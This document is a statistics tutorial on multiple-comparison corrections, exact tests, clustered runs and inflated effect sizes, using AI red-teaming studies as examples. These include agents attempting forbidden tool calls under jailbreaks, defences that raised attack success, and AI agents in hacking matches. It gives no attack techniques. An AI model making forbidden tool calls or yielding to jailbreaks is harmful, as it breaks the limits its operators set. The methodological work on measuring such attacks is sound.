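| Permutation of the largest lead | Whether the best lead exceeds what luck would give if no setting mattered | Set by the shuffles | 35 to 40 points, increases only |
| Scheffé | Whether a pattern noticed in the results holds up | 4.59 | 58 points |

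None of these methods can fix a p-value that was wrong before correction. For instance, when two attacks are tested on the same goals, their outcomes are paired, and Abuah's language does not allow a test that treats them as independent. With very small cells, even the smallest possible p-value may be above the corrected threshold.

### Eighteen planned comparisons

Krishnamachari advises researchers to correct for multiple comparisons when they remove or change several components of a system one at a time (ablation). Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) make this correction in *Mind the GAP*, a study of AI agents with access to tools such as databases. They tested six models on jailbreak scenarios in six regulated fields, such as finance and medicine, using three versions of the standing instructions: one was neutral, one told the agent to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged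 it to use its tools. The main outcome was the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call.

Three versions make three pairs, so six models give 18 comparisons, which the paper describes as planned. All 18 had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 0.05/18 ≈ 0.0028, and 16 remained significant. The other two compared neutral with tool-encouraging instructions, with p = 0.007 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and p = 0.017 for Kimi K2.5. Holm's procedure, which gives the same protection against false positives, would have kept all 18 because its thresholds for these two are 0.025 and 0.05.

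The comparisons were two-sided, so they could detect an effect in either direction. Encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use its tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, the opposite of what happened with the other five models. The p-value was about 10<sup>−32</sup>, so no correction for multiple comparisons would change the conclusion. Cartagena and Teixeira then looked for a reason and found that the model had made fewer tool calls of any kind, though they do not claim to know why.

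The paper reports uncorrected p-values for differences between fields, between scenarios, and between requests that name a tool and requests that only state a goal, and it labels all these comparisons exploratory. In the last comparison, GPT-5.2 had p = 0.018 and the other five models had p-values above 0.10. The paper calls the GPT-5.2 result significant, but with six models tested, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0083. Naming the tool also increased forbidden calls in three fields and reduced them in another, so this result looks more like a lead to follow up than a finding.

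Dependence between runs is a bigger threat to the main results than the choice of correction. Each combination of model and instructions has about 756 runs, nine for each of 84 prompts. If repeated runs of a prompt tend to agree, the effective sample is smaller than 756 and the p-values are too low. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this, and they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per prompt, about 84 per combination, for 100 random seeds. Of the 16 comparisons that had survived correction, 13 remained significant, including the change from neutral to safety instructions for all six models. The three that dropped out had the smallest effects. Some dependence remains because the 84 prompts are two phrasings each of 42 scenarios, but improvements such as GPT-5.2's from 31% to 73% are too large for it to explain.

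### The case for leaving tests uncorrected

Other researchers decline to correct and say so. Two papers from August 2026 give different reasons.

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested jailbreak defences on six open-weight models with 100 prompts. Five of the defences handled single-turn attacks, giving 30 combinations of model and defence to compare with the undefended model. In 11 of these, attacks succeeded in a larger share of conversations with the defence than without it. They did not adjust for the 30 comparisons, arguing that marking these 11 increases is descriptive and that every inferential claim has its own test.

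The reason is sound for a table that shows all 30 cells. But the text also says that defences sometimes make models less safe. Its main example is a rise from 24% to 38% for Microsoft's Phi-4, which it attributes to the defence. The standard test gives p ≈ 0.03 for that difference, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for 30 comparisons. A paired test might give stronger evidence, since both cells used the same prompts, but it would need the results for each prompt.

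Correcting the p-values would have shown that DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0% to 11% under another defence was a better example. That rise is smaller, but its uncorrected p-value of about 0.0007 is low enough to remain significant after correction. The count of 11 rises is less informative than it seems, because seven of them come from four models that refused every undefended attack and so could not improve. For the other two models, the rate rose in four cells and fell in six.

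*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) examines how three small models explain rare tool failures and is not a red-teaming study. It reports 18 significance tests at the 0.05 level without correction. Mao argues that a mechanical correction would not make the paper more honest, because each result already comes with an effect size and standard error, and asks readers to treat every p-value as exploratory.

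One of the paper's own results shows the risk. In an earlier analysis of 120 trials, telling the model directly about a failure shortened its explanation by about five words (p = 0.0095). With 210 trials, the difference shrank to under four words and p rose to 0.109, and Mao withdrew the claim. The earlier result would have failed the Bonferroni threshold for 18 tests, 0.0028. The paper's strongest result, that models' stated confidence varies less when they explain failures in batches, would pass it, with p < 0.0001. An effect of disclosure on confidence (p = 0.006) would fail Bonferroni but pass Benjamini–Hochberg. The exploratory label comes late in the paper, after the text has called the disclosure effect on confidence "real" and other effects "confirmed".

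Rubin makes the more principled case against routine correction. If a researcher runs 20 tests and draws 20 separate conclusions, the chance of at least one error is 64% when no effect exists, but the chance of a false positive in any particular test is still 5%. A researcher who cares only about the separate conclusions loses power by correcting and gains nothing. Rubin adds that correcting for "at least one" error supports only the claim that some effect exists, not a claim about which one. But Holm proved that his correction limits the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis, whichever ones are true, so a researcher can name the variants that pass.

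Rubin's argument is reasonable for planned comparisons that a study reports in full, but it doesn't cover the headline result of a sweep. If a study highlights variant D because it ranked first among twelve, "Variant D beats the baseline" is not a separate conclusion, since any of the twelve could have been the headline result.

The most practical objection to correction is that it makes real effects easier to miss. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that Bonferroni makes sense only if real effects are rare and false positives are so much worse than misses that power of a few percent is acceptable. Power can fall that low in small sweeps. In the earlier example of a variant that raises the success rate from 20% to 35%, correcting for twelve comparisons cuts power from 18% to about 3% with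 20 runs per cell, and from 66% to 31% with 100. Reaching 80% power then takes about 242 runs per cell instead of 138. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* gives the example of an airport metal detector, where a miss is dangerous and adjustment can be counterproductive.

A red team is in a similar position when it decides what to investigate. A false alarm may lead to a few hundred extra runs, while a miss may leave a weakness in a released model, so it is sensible to follow up uncorrected results. A confirmed break-in needs no significance test. The argument is weaker for published claims about which factor or defence matters, because a false positive can lead others to build on a useless attack or drop a defence that works.

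Greenland and Hofman also warn that leaving everything uncorrected is very misleading in exploratory searches through many weak possibilities, which is a fair description of most sweeps. They prefer hierarchical models, which estimate all the effects together and pull each one towards the average, more strongly when the data are noisy. In the earlier example, where the top setting led the average by 22 points but only about 12 were real, such a model would estimate a lead of roughly 12. Statisticians can hold both views of the problem. Gelman (2014) notes in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* that he co-wrote both "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons" and the paper on forking paths.

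## What can Fisher's exact test show with few runs per setting?

Most of the p-values so far come from a large-sample approximation, which assumes that the difference between two success rates is normally distributed. This approximation is poor with 10 runs per cell. If a baseline succeeds in 0 of 10 runs and a variant in 5 of 10, the approximation gives p ≈ 0.010. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead and gives p = 0.033.

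### Counting the possible tables

| Cell | Successes | Failures | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Variant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The test takes the totals as fixed. Five of the 20 runs succeeded, and if the setting makes no difference, those five are equally likely to be any five of the 20. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs from 20, and in 252 of them all five belong to the variant. With *n* runs per cell and *s* successes in total, the probability that the baseline gets exactly *x* of them is

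$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{n}{s-x}}{\binom{2n}{s}}$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution. It gives the following probabilities for the example.

| Baseline successes | Variant successes | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 252 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 4 | 2,100 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 3 | 5,400 | 0.348 |
| 3 | 2 | 5,400 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,100 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0 | 252 | 0.016 |

A one-sided test counts only the tables that favour the variant at least as strongly as the observed one, so p = 252/15,504 = 0.016. A two-sided test also counts equally extreme tables in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.033. A red team that cares only about stronger attacks can reasonably use the one-sided test, but only if it chose the direction before seeing the counts. Abuah's programming language enforces this by allowing a one-sided test only for a comparison that the analyst registered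 before loading the outcomes.

When the cells differ in size, a two-sided test can define "equally extreme" in more than one way. Suppose the baseline succeeds in 0 of 20 runs and the variant in 3 of 10. The one-sided p-value is 0.030. Some software doubles it, which gives 0.059. The more common rule adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. No table in the other direction is that improbable, so the two-sided p-value stays at 0.030. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing both p-values can therefore choose whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level.

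### The smallest p-value a cell can give

With few runs per cell, only a few different tables are possible, which limits how small the p-value can get. The most extreme result is no successes in one cell and all successes in the other. If each cell has *n* runs, the two-sided p-value for that result is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* runs from 2*n*. For 3 runs per cell that is 2/20 = 0.10, so a pilot of that size can't reach significance at the 0.05 level.

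The next table also shows how many successes a variant needs for significance if the baseline never succeeds, for a single comparison and for twelve with a Bonferroni correction (threshold 0.0042).

| Runs per cell | Smallest two-sided p | Successes needed, one comparison | Successes needed, twelve comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | 0.029 | 4 | Impossible |
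| 5 | 0.008 | 4 | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.002 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | Below 0.00001 | 5 | 8 |

A researcher who compares twelve variants with a baseline at 5 runs per cell therefore knows before starting that no comparison can be significant after Bonferroni correction. Holm's procedure doesn't help, because its first threshold is the same. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, two variants that both scored 5/5 against the baseline's 0/5 would just pass, because the second threshold is 0.0083.

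The requirements are much stricter when the baseline sometimes succeeds. Against a baseline of 2/10, only a variant that succeeds in all ten runs is significant after correction for twelve comparisons. With 20 runs per cell and a baseline of 4/20, the variant needs 11 successes to be significant in a single comparison and 14 after correction for twelve comparisons.

The smallest attainable p-value also depends on how many runs succeed overall. *CALDERA*, which describes a search for genetic variants in bacteria, explains that the row and column totals alone determine this minimum. With 10 runs in each of two settings and four successes in total, it is 0.087. Tests on a very robust model often have this few successes because hardly any attack works.

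### Why the test is cautious

When two attack settings have the same true success rate and few runs each, Fisher's exact test gives far fewer false positives than its 5% level permits. With 10 runs per setting and a true success rate of 20% in both, the false-positive rate is only 0.8%, and it never exceeds about 1.3% at any shared success rate. Only certain p-values are possible with so few runs. With 10 per setting, they jump from 0.033 to 0.057, so the false-positive rate can never reach 5%.

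Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed, which leaves larger gaps between the possible p-values. A red team fixes only the number of runs, and in 1945 the statistician George Barnard proposed a test that does the same. For every true success rate that both cells could share, it calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is the highest of these probabilities. Boschloo's test, from 1970, works the same way but uses Fisher's p-value to rank how extreme the results are, so it never gives a larger p-value than Fisher's test.

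For 0/10 against 5/10, both newer tests give p ≈ 0.013, while Fisher's test gives 0.033. For 1/10 against 6/10, they give 0.023 and Fisher's test gives 0.057, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level only with the newer tests. If the true rates are 10% and 60%, Boschloo's test detects the difference in 66% of studies with 10 runs per setting, and Fisher's test detects it in 47%.

These tests also lower the smallest possible p-value. If both cells share a true rate of one half, the chance of a perfect split in either direction is 2/4<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of runs per cell, and no other shared rate makes it higher. The smallest p-value is then 0.031 with 3 runs per cell and 0.002 with 5. A result of 5/5 against 0/5 can therefore survive a correction for twelve comparisons, provided the researcher planned to use one of these tests.

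Sewell (2023), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, counts 861 possible results of an imaginary drug trial with 40 patients in one group and 20 in the other. The first drug is significantly better in 260 of them by Fisher's one-sided test and in 280 by Boschloo's version. Sewell, who wants to replace all such tests with Bayesian methods, calls Fisher's test incorrect for a trial that fixes only the group sizes. That goes too far, because the test loses power but its false-positive rate stays below the stated level. Some statisticians also defend fixing the total number of successes, arguing that it contains almost no information about which group does better, and Barnard himself later came to agree with them.

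Sewell also shows that if a researcher tries four valid tests and keeps the most favourable, 283 of the 861 results look significant. Only 268 remain significant after allowing for the choice, which is fewer than Boschloo's test finds alone. A red team should name its test in advance and use it even if another would give a smaller p-value.

### Dropping comparisons that could never succeed

Ordinary corrections for multiple comparisons make Fisher's exact test even more conservative. Bonferroni reserves part of the permitted error for every comparison, including those whose smallest attainable p-value is above the threshold. *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* (2016) points out that these comparisons can't produce a false positive, so none of the error needs to be reserved for them.

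Tarone's method, published in 1990, removes them first. *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) describes a simple form of it:

1. For each comparison, calculate the smallest p-value that its totals allow.
2. Drop every comparison for which that value is above the usual Bonferroni threshold.
3. Apply the Bonferroni correction to the comparisons that remain.

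Suppose a researcher runs a new attack and a baseline attack 10 times each on each of twelve models. On eight of the models, the two attacks together succeed at most three times in 20 runs, so the smallest attainable p-value on each is at least 0.21. On the other four they succeed 7, 9, 10 and 12 times, so each of these models could pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/12 = 0.0042. Using Tarone's correction, the researcher drops the first eight models and tests the other four at 0.05/4 = 0.0125. If one attack accounts for eight of the nine successes on the second of these four models, the p-value is 0.0055, which is significant under Tarone's correction but not under Bonferroni's.

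The researcher must choose which comparisons to drop based on their total successes, without looking at how those successes split between the attacks. Dropping the models on which the new attack did badly would be cherry-picking. The example also gives each model its own baseline runs. If twelve variants share one baseline, their totals together give some information about the baseline's results, so the same simple argument no longer establishes the guarantee. The permutation test of the largest lead is safer in that case.

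Tarone's method helps most in small studies. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (2017) reports simulations of ten Fisher tests in which most of the effects were real. With samples of 25, the chance of detecting at least one real effect was 14.9% with Bonferroni and 19.8% with Tarone. With samples of 50, the two were nearly equal, at 46.1% and 46.3%. A modified Bonferroni procedure did better than both, at 31.4% with samples of 25 and 60.7% with samples of 50.

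### An exact test of a chosen table

Fisher's exact test calculates exact probabilities for one table, but it doesn't correct for how the researcher chose that table. In the invented sweep, with twelve useless variants and 20 runs per cell, the test falsely finds that a variant picked in advance beats the baseline in about 1.1% of sweeps. If the researcher tests whichever variant came top, this rises to about 7%. The large-sample test gave 2.5% and 14%. Fisher's test roughly halves both numbers because it is more conservative, but selection still multiplies the false positives more than sixfold.

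### Repeated runs on the same goals

Fisher's test assumes independent runs. Red teams often break this assumption by running the same few goals several times, since runs on the same goal tend to have similar outcomes.

Suppose each cell has 20 runs, four on each of the same five goals. The variant succeeds in all four runs on two of the goals and never on the other three, and the baseline never succeeds. Fisher's test on 8/20 against 0/20 gives p = 0.003. If the claim concerns just these five goals, and the runs on each goal are independent, the low p-value is justified, because the variant clearly works on two of them. If the claim concerns harmful requests in general, the sample is only five goals, and beating the baseline on two of them could easily be luck.

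A cluster permutation test treats each goal as one unit. In the sign-flip version, the researcher subtracts the baseline's successes from the variant's on each goal. If the setting has no effect, each difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The researcher therefore tries every combination of signs and counts how often the total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. Here only two differences are nonzero, so there are four combinations. Two of them give a total at least that far from zero, so p = 0.50.

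Running each goal more times gives a more precise estimate of its success rate but doesn't increase the number of goals. The unit of analysis may have to be larger than a goal, for instance if several goals are rewordings of one request.

### Pairs of runs on the same goal

If each goal gets one run under each setting, the runs form pairs. An easy goal tends to succeed under both settings and a hard one under neither, but Fisher's test does not account for this. McNemar's test uses only the discordant goals, those where the attack succeeded under exactly one setting. If the settings are equally good, a discordant goal is equally likely to have succeeded under either one.

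If the baseline succeeds on 4 of 20 goals and the variant succeeds on 10 of the same 20, Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.096 regardless of how many goals both succeed on, while McNemar's p-value depends on that number.

| Both succeed | Only the variant | Only the baseline | McNemar's p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 goals | 6 goals | 0 goals | 0.031 |
| 2 goals | 8 goals | 2 goals | 0.11 |
| 0 goals | 10 goals | 4 goals | 0.18 |

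In the first row, the variant succeeds on every goal the baseline does and on six more, and the difference is significant under the paired test but not under Fisher's test. In the last row, the two settings succeed on entirely different goals, and the paired test gives the larger p-value. Unlike ignoring clusters, which usually makes the p-value too small, ignoring the pairs usually makes it too large, because attacks on the same goals usually give results more like the first row.

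| Test | Data it suits | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's | Independent runs in two separate cells | 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* runs from 2*n* |
| McNemar's | One run per goal under each setting, goals independent | 2/2<sup>*d*</sup>, with *d* discordant goals |
| Cluster sign-flip | Several related runs per cluster under each setting | 2/2<sup>*c*</sup>, with *c* clusters whose difference is not zero |

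McNemar's test thus needs at least six discordant goals to reach 0.05, and at least nine after a Bonferroni correction for twelve comparisons.

The sign-flip test's smallest possible p-value can be too large for any claim in a family to pass correction for multiple comparisons. Abuah's leaderboard of software agents contains tasks from 12 code repositories, and tasks from the same repository are probably related. With 12 repositories, the smallest possible p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The Bonferroni threshold for the leaderboard's 8,911 comparisons is about 0.000006, so no difference between two agents could pass. When Abuah instead treated all 468 tasks as independent, some p-values changed by a factor of up to 48, and the sequential procedure accepted 5,518 claims.

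*Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search* (Ono Filho, 2026) uses a factorial design to test whether three additions to a language model's prompt help it search for better mathematical constructions. The main comparison was between all three additions and none. On the first six problems, the full set won four times, tied once and narrowly lost once, for p = 0.0625. Ono Filho notes that this is the lowest possible p-value (4/64) with one tie and one loss among six problems. Even a large average gain therefore couldn't produce a significant result.

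Ono Filho then added three problems under a preregistered plan, and p fell to 0.023 for all nine. Both p-values match the published results for each problem only if the tests are one-sided. The two-sided values are 0.125 for the original six problems and 0.047 for all nine. The second test isn't independent confirmation, because it includes the original six problems. Ono Filho acknowledges this and gets a p-value of about 0.08 from a method that combines the two stages.

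### Was the attack and defence study conservative?

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents compete in 23 hacking matches. In each match, two teams had identical vulnerable machines, and each team used one agent to attack the opponent's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 46 teams, 13 broke into the opposing machine (28.3%) and 25 patched a vulnerability in their own (54.3%). Fisher's exact test comparing the two rates gave p = 0.0193.

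The team knew that the data were paired but treated them as independent. They called this the more conservative choice and argued that a paired analysis could only strengthen a significant result. Readers can check that argument using the team's published table of results.

The paired results support them, but only narrowly. Eight teams both patched and broke in, 16 did neither, 17 only patched and 5 only broke in. McNemar's test gives p ≈ 0.017, close to 0.0193, because success at one task barely predicts success at the other.

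The argument leaves out clustering. Both teams in a match face the same kind of machine, and in 16 of the 23 matches either both patched it or neither did. A sign-flip test with each match as a unit gives p ≈ 0.049. Four machines also appear in two matches each, and treating each machine as a unit raises p to about 0.13. Patching has 12 more successes than breaking in, and three of the repeated machines account for 11 of those 12. Treating the teams as independent was therefore not conservative for a claim about AI agents in general.

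Balassone and colleagues' broader conclusion, which doesn't rest on this p-value, is that the defenders' advantage disappears under stricter definitions of success. When a defender also had to keep its services fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, which was not significantly different from the attackers' 28.3% (p = 0.81). They interpret this as near-parity, but their 95% interval for the difference runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so either side could have a considerable advantage.

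### Eight cases counted as 24 runs

In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026), clustering and multiple comparisons both undermine the same results. Kwon tested four AI systems that review code on eight files, each with a planted defect. Every system reviewed each file three times. One version of Kwon's system made a single pass. Two others made a second pass, one with another model's list of findings and one without it. The fourth system was an outside tool.

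Kwon first treated the three repetitions of each of the eight files as 24 independent runs. Kwon later used a sign-flip test with each file as one unit, and applied Holm's procedure to both sets of p-values.

| Comparison | Defects found, out of 24 | Fisher's p | Fisher's p after Holm | Sign-flip p | Sign-flip p after Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes with list, one pass | 18, 14 | 0.359 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
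| Two passes without list, one pass | 22, 14 | 0.017 | 0.068 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Two passes with list, outside tool | 18, 9 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| Two passes without list, with list | 22, 18 | 0.245 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Two of the four comparisons looked significant at first, but neither remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons or after treating the files as clusters; either correction alone is enough. With both corrections, the smallest p-value is 0.25. Kwon changed the analysis after seeing the data, which is normally suspicious, but the change went against the study's own main result, and Kwon published the old and new p-values side by side.

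The repetitions added little information. Each of the four systems reviewed eight files, and in 21 of the 32 combinations of system and file, the system found the defect either all three times or never. In the comparison of 22 with 14, the two-pass version did better on five files and tied on three. With three ties, five wins and no losses is the best possible result, and its p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

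The gap of eight defects also has another explanation, since six of the eight were already present after the first pass. All three versions of Kwon's system used identical prompts for that pass, so their results should have been equivalent, but they found 14, 15 and 20 defects. The version that found 20 added two more in its second pass, for a total of 22. Kwon could not rule out that the model version or its settings had changed between runs.

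Kwon compared the findings before and after the second pass within each version. The second pass found three more defects in one version and two more in the other, and lost none, with McNemar p-values of 0.25 and 0.50. All five additional findings came from the same file.

Kwon calculates that, if the better system never loses on a file, a follow-up would need 12 files for 80% power if that system wins on 60% of them, and 25 files if it wins on 30%. Running the original eight files more often could turn some ties into wins, but the sign-flip p-value for eight files can't fall below 2/256, or about 0.008.

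## How should Cohen's h be read for a setting chosen because it did best?

A p-value depends on the number of runs as well as on the size of the difference, so many studies report an effect size beside it. For two success rates a common choice is Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The angles are in radians. A rate of 20% becomes 0.93 and a rate of 40% becomes 1.37, so a rise from 20% to 40% gives h = 0.44.

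### What the transformation does

If the true success rate is *p*, the rate observed over *n* runs has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which is more than five times as large at 50% as at 5%. A gap of a given size is therefore harder to detect near 50% than near 0% or 100%. With 46 runs per cell, a test at the 5% level detects a difference between 45% and 65% about 48% of the time, and a difference between 5% and 25% about 82% of the time.

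The arcsine transformation evens this out. Its slope at *p* is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so it stretches the scale most where the random error is smallest. Multiplying the variance by the square of the slope cancels *p*(1 − *p*) and leaves 1/*n*. For two independent cells, the standard error of h is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

whatever the two rates are. Cohen proposed labels for three values of h. The table shows the higher rate that each value implies for three lower rates.

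| Label | h | From 5% | From 20% | From 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 10% | 29% | 50% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 21% | 43% | 65% |
| Large | 0.8 | 34% | 58% | 78% |

Cohen advised readers to avoid the labels "small", "medium" and "large" wherever theory or experience in their field gave them a better standard. This advice matters for red teaming because the labels don't reflect what the attack achieves. An attack that raises the rate of a catastrophic response from 0% to 1% has an h of 0.20, which counts as small.

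### One success in ten runs

If a variant succeeds in 1 of 10 runs and the baseline in 0 of 10, h is 0.64, between medium and large, although the whole effect comes from one run and Fisher's exact test gives p = 1. One success against none gives an h of 0.93 with 5 runs per cell, 0.45 with 20 and 0.20 with 100.

The standard error is a better guide than a label such as "medium". With 20 runs per cell, the 95% interval is the observed h plus or minus 0.62, so a "medium" result is compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.2 takes about 190 runs per cell.

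Even this interval is unreliable when successes are rare. With 10 runs and a true rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the transformed rate is about 0.41, while the formula gives 0.32. A standard adjustment replaces an observed rate of zero with 1/(4*n*), which lowers the h for 1/10 against 0/10 from 0.64 to 0.33. Ten runs can establish little about an effect size that depends this much on a convention.

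### Near 0% and 100%

The next table compares h with two other measures for a rise of five percentage points. The odds ratio divides the odds of success under one setting by the odds under the other.

| Rise | Percentage points | h | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 5 | 0.45 | Infinite |
| 1% to 6% | 5 | 0.29 | 6.3 |
| 20% to 25% | 5 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| 94% to 99% | 5 | 0.29 | 6.3 |
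| 95% to 100% | 5 | 0.45 | Infinite |

For a given difference in percentage points, both h and the odds ratio grow as the success rates approach 0% or 100%. Cohen's h can never exceed π, but the odds ratio has no limit and is useless when a cell has no successes or no failures. Percentage points are the easiest measure to interpret because they translate directly into extra successful attacks per hundred runs, while h is more useful for planning how many runs to collect.

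Cartagena and Teixeira report h for each model's widest gap in the share of safe runs between two versions of its standing instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's share ranged from 74% to 95%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 21% to 50%. The gaps are 21 and 29 points, but both have an h of 0.62, because h gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100% and Claude's rates are closer to that end of the scale. A reader who saw only h would think the two models were equally sensitive to their instructions.

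### The best of twelve, measured in h

In the invented sweep, with 20 runs per cell, the best of twelve useless variants has an expected observed success rate of 35%. Against the known baseline rate of 20%, that gives an h of about 0.34, even though the true h is zero.

This inflation is easy to estimate because the random error in a transformed rate hardly depends on the rate. If *m* settings are equally good, the best one's h overstates the truth by roughly κ<sub>*m*</sub>/√*n*, where κ<sub>*m*</sub> is the constant in Hu and Tang's formula. For twelve settings with 20 runs each, the estimate is 1.63/√20 = 0.36, close to the exact figure. Keeping the expected inflation for twelve settings below 0.2, the size of a "small" effect, takes at least 67 runs per setting.

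Cartagena and Teixeira's gaps are also selected, since each is the widest of the three gaps between versions of the instructions. If the version had no effect, the widest gap would average about 1.69/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent runs per version. That is 0.06 if all 756 runs per version are independent, and 0.18 if *n* is only 84, the number of distinct prompts. The smallest gap they report is 0.62, so selection cannot account for much of it.

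### Filtering on significance

Many researchers report the top variant only if it is significant, which inflates the reported effect further. With a baseline of 4 successes in 20, Fisher's test requires at least 11 for significance, so every significant result has an h of at least 0.74, however small the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, measure this with the exaggeration ratio, which is the average absolute size of the statistically significant estimates divided by the true effect. If the estimates are normally distributed, the ratio is 1.12 at 80% power and becomes troublesome when power falls below 50%. The table applies their calculation to a single variant, chosen in advance, that raises the true success rate from 20% to 40%.

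| Runs per cell | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Average significant h | Variant's rate implied by that h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 2.5 | 1.11 | 73% |
| 20 | 29% | 1.8 | 0.82 | 59% |
| 40 | 51% | 1.4 | 0.62 | 49% |
| 81 | 80% | 1.1 | 0.50 | 43% |

Choosing the top variant of twelve would push the estimates higher still.

In Gelman and Carlin's main example, a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for everyone else (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggests that any real difference is well under one percentage point. In a survey of this size, only a difference of at least 6.5 points would be significant. Even if the true difference were one point, significant results would overstate it eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign.

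The calculation needs a guess at the true effect from outside the study. Researchers usually have no literature to base that guess on for a new jailbreak, as they do for sex ratios. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that researchers would learn the same lesson from the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that can be significant. Gelman, in a reply on the same page, still recommends exaggeration ratios for regular use, though he seldom needs them himself because he rarely selects results by significance. Lakens's alternative is easier to apply to a small sweep because it doesn't require guessing the true effect. With 20 runs per cell, the critical h is about 0.62. But it doesn't give the likely size of the exaggeration, which a researcher needs to know when planning a follow-up.

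### What an inflated h does to the follow-up

Researchers often use the effect from a first study to decide how many runs the next one needs. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{h^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{h^2}$$

Suppose a variant's true success rate is 40% against a baseline of 20%, but it scored 55% in the sweep. The observed h is 0.74, and the sample-size formula gives 29 runs per arm for 80% power. The true h is 0.44, so a follow-up of that size has only about 39% power, and the researcher might abandon an attack that doubles the success rate. Reaching 80% power takes about 81 runs per arm, or about 90 with Fisher's exact test.

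The 55% in this example is not an extreme piece of bad luck, since it is only just high enough to be significant.

Gelman and Carlin warn against sizing a study on preliminary results for this reason. They are also wary of the usual alternative, sizing it on the smallest effect that would matter, because that effect can be larger than the true one. The alternative is still much safer for a red team. If the team decides that a rise of 15 points would matter and collects about 138 runs per arm, a clearly null result is at least evidence against a rise of that size.

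### Correcting the winner without new runs

Statisticians have several ways to correct the estimate for the top-scoring variant using only the original sweep. They can be compared on an example sweep of twelve variants with 20 runs each, in which the variants had 11, 8, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 2 successes. The top variant scored 55% and the average variant 27%.

**Shrinkage** pulls each estimate towards the average, as do the hierarchical models that Greenland and Hofman recommend. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, describe a version in which each setting keeps a share *w* of its distance from the average:

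$$w=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

Here *s*<sup>2</sup> is the variance of the true rates and *e*<sup>2</sup> is the variance due to chance. On the arcsine scale, *e*<sup>2</sup> is 1/20 = 0.05. The twelve observed values have a variance of about 0.075, which leaves 0.025 for *s*<sup>2</sup>, so *w* is one third. The best setting's estimated rate falls from 55% to 35%.

Shrinkage assumes that the true rates come from one common distribution. If the top variant is a different kind of attack and is far better than the others, the method will underestimate its success rate. Twelve settings also give only a rough estimate of *s*<sup>2</sup>. Across the 95% interval for the observed variance, the corrected estimate could be from 26% to 48%.

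**Conditional inference** accounts for the winning setting being reported only because it beat the runner-up. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) derives how the winner's score would vary across data sets in which the same setting wins. If the settings' scores are independent with normal errors, this is a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true rate at which the winner, given that it won, would have had a 50% chance of scoring higher than it did.

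The correction in the example is small, from 55% to 53%, because the best setting leads by three successes, so the cut-off has little effect. The interval changes more, with its lower end dropping from 33% to 22%. If the runner-up had scored 10 instead of 8, the estimate would fall to 41% and the lower end of the interval to 0%. Berman and colleagues note that near-ties can make such intervals infinitely long. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid, which limits the length by combining the conditional interval with one that covers all the options at once. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid was stable but too wide.

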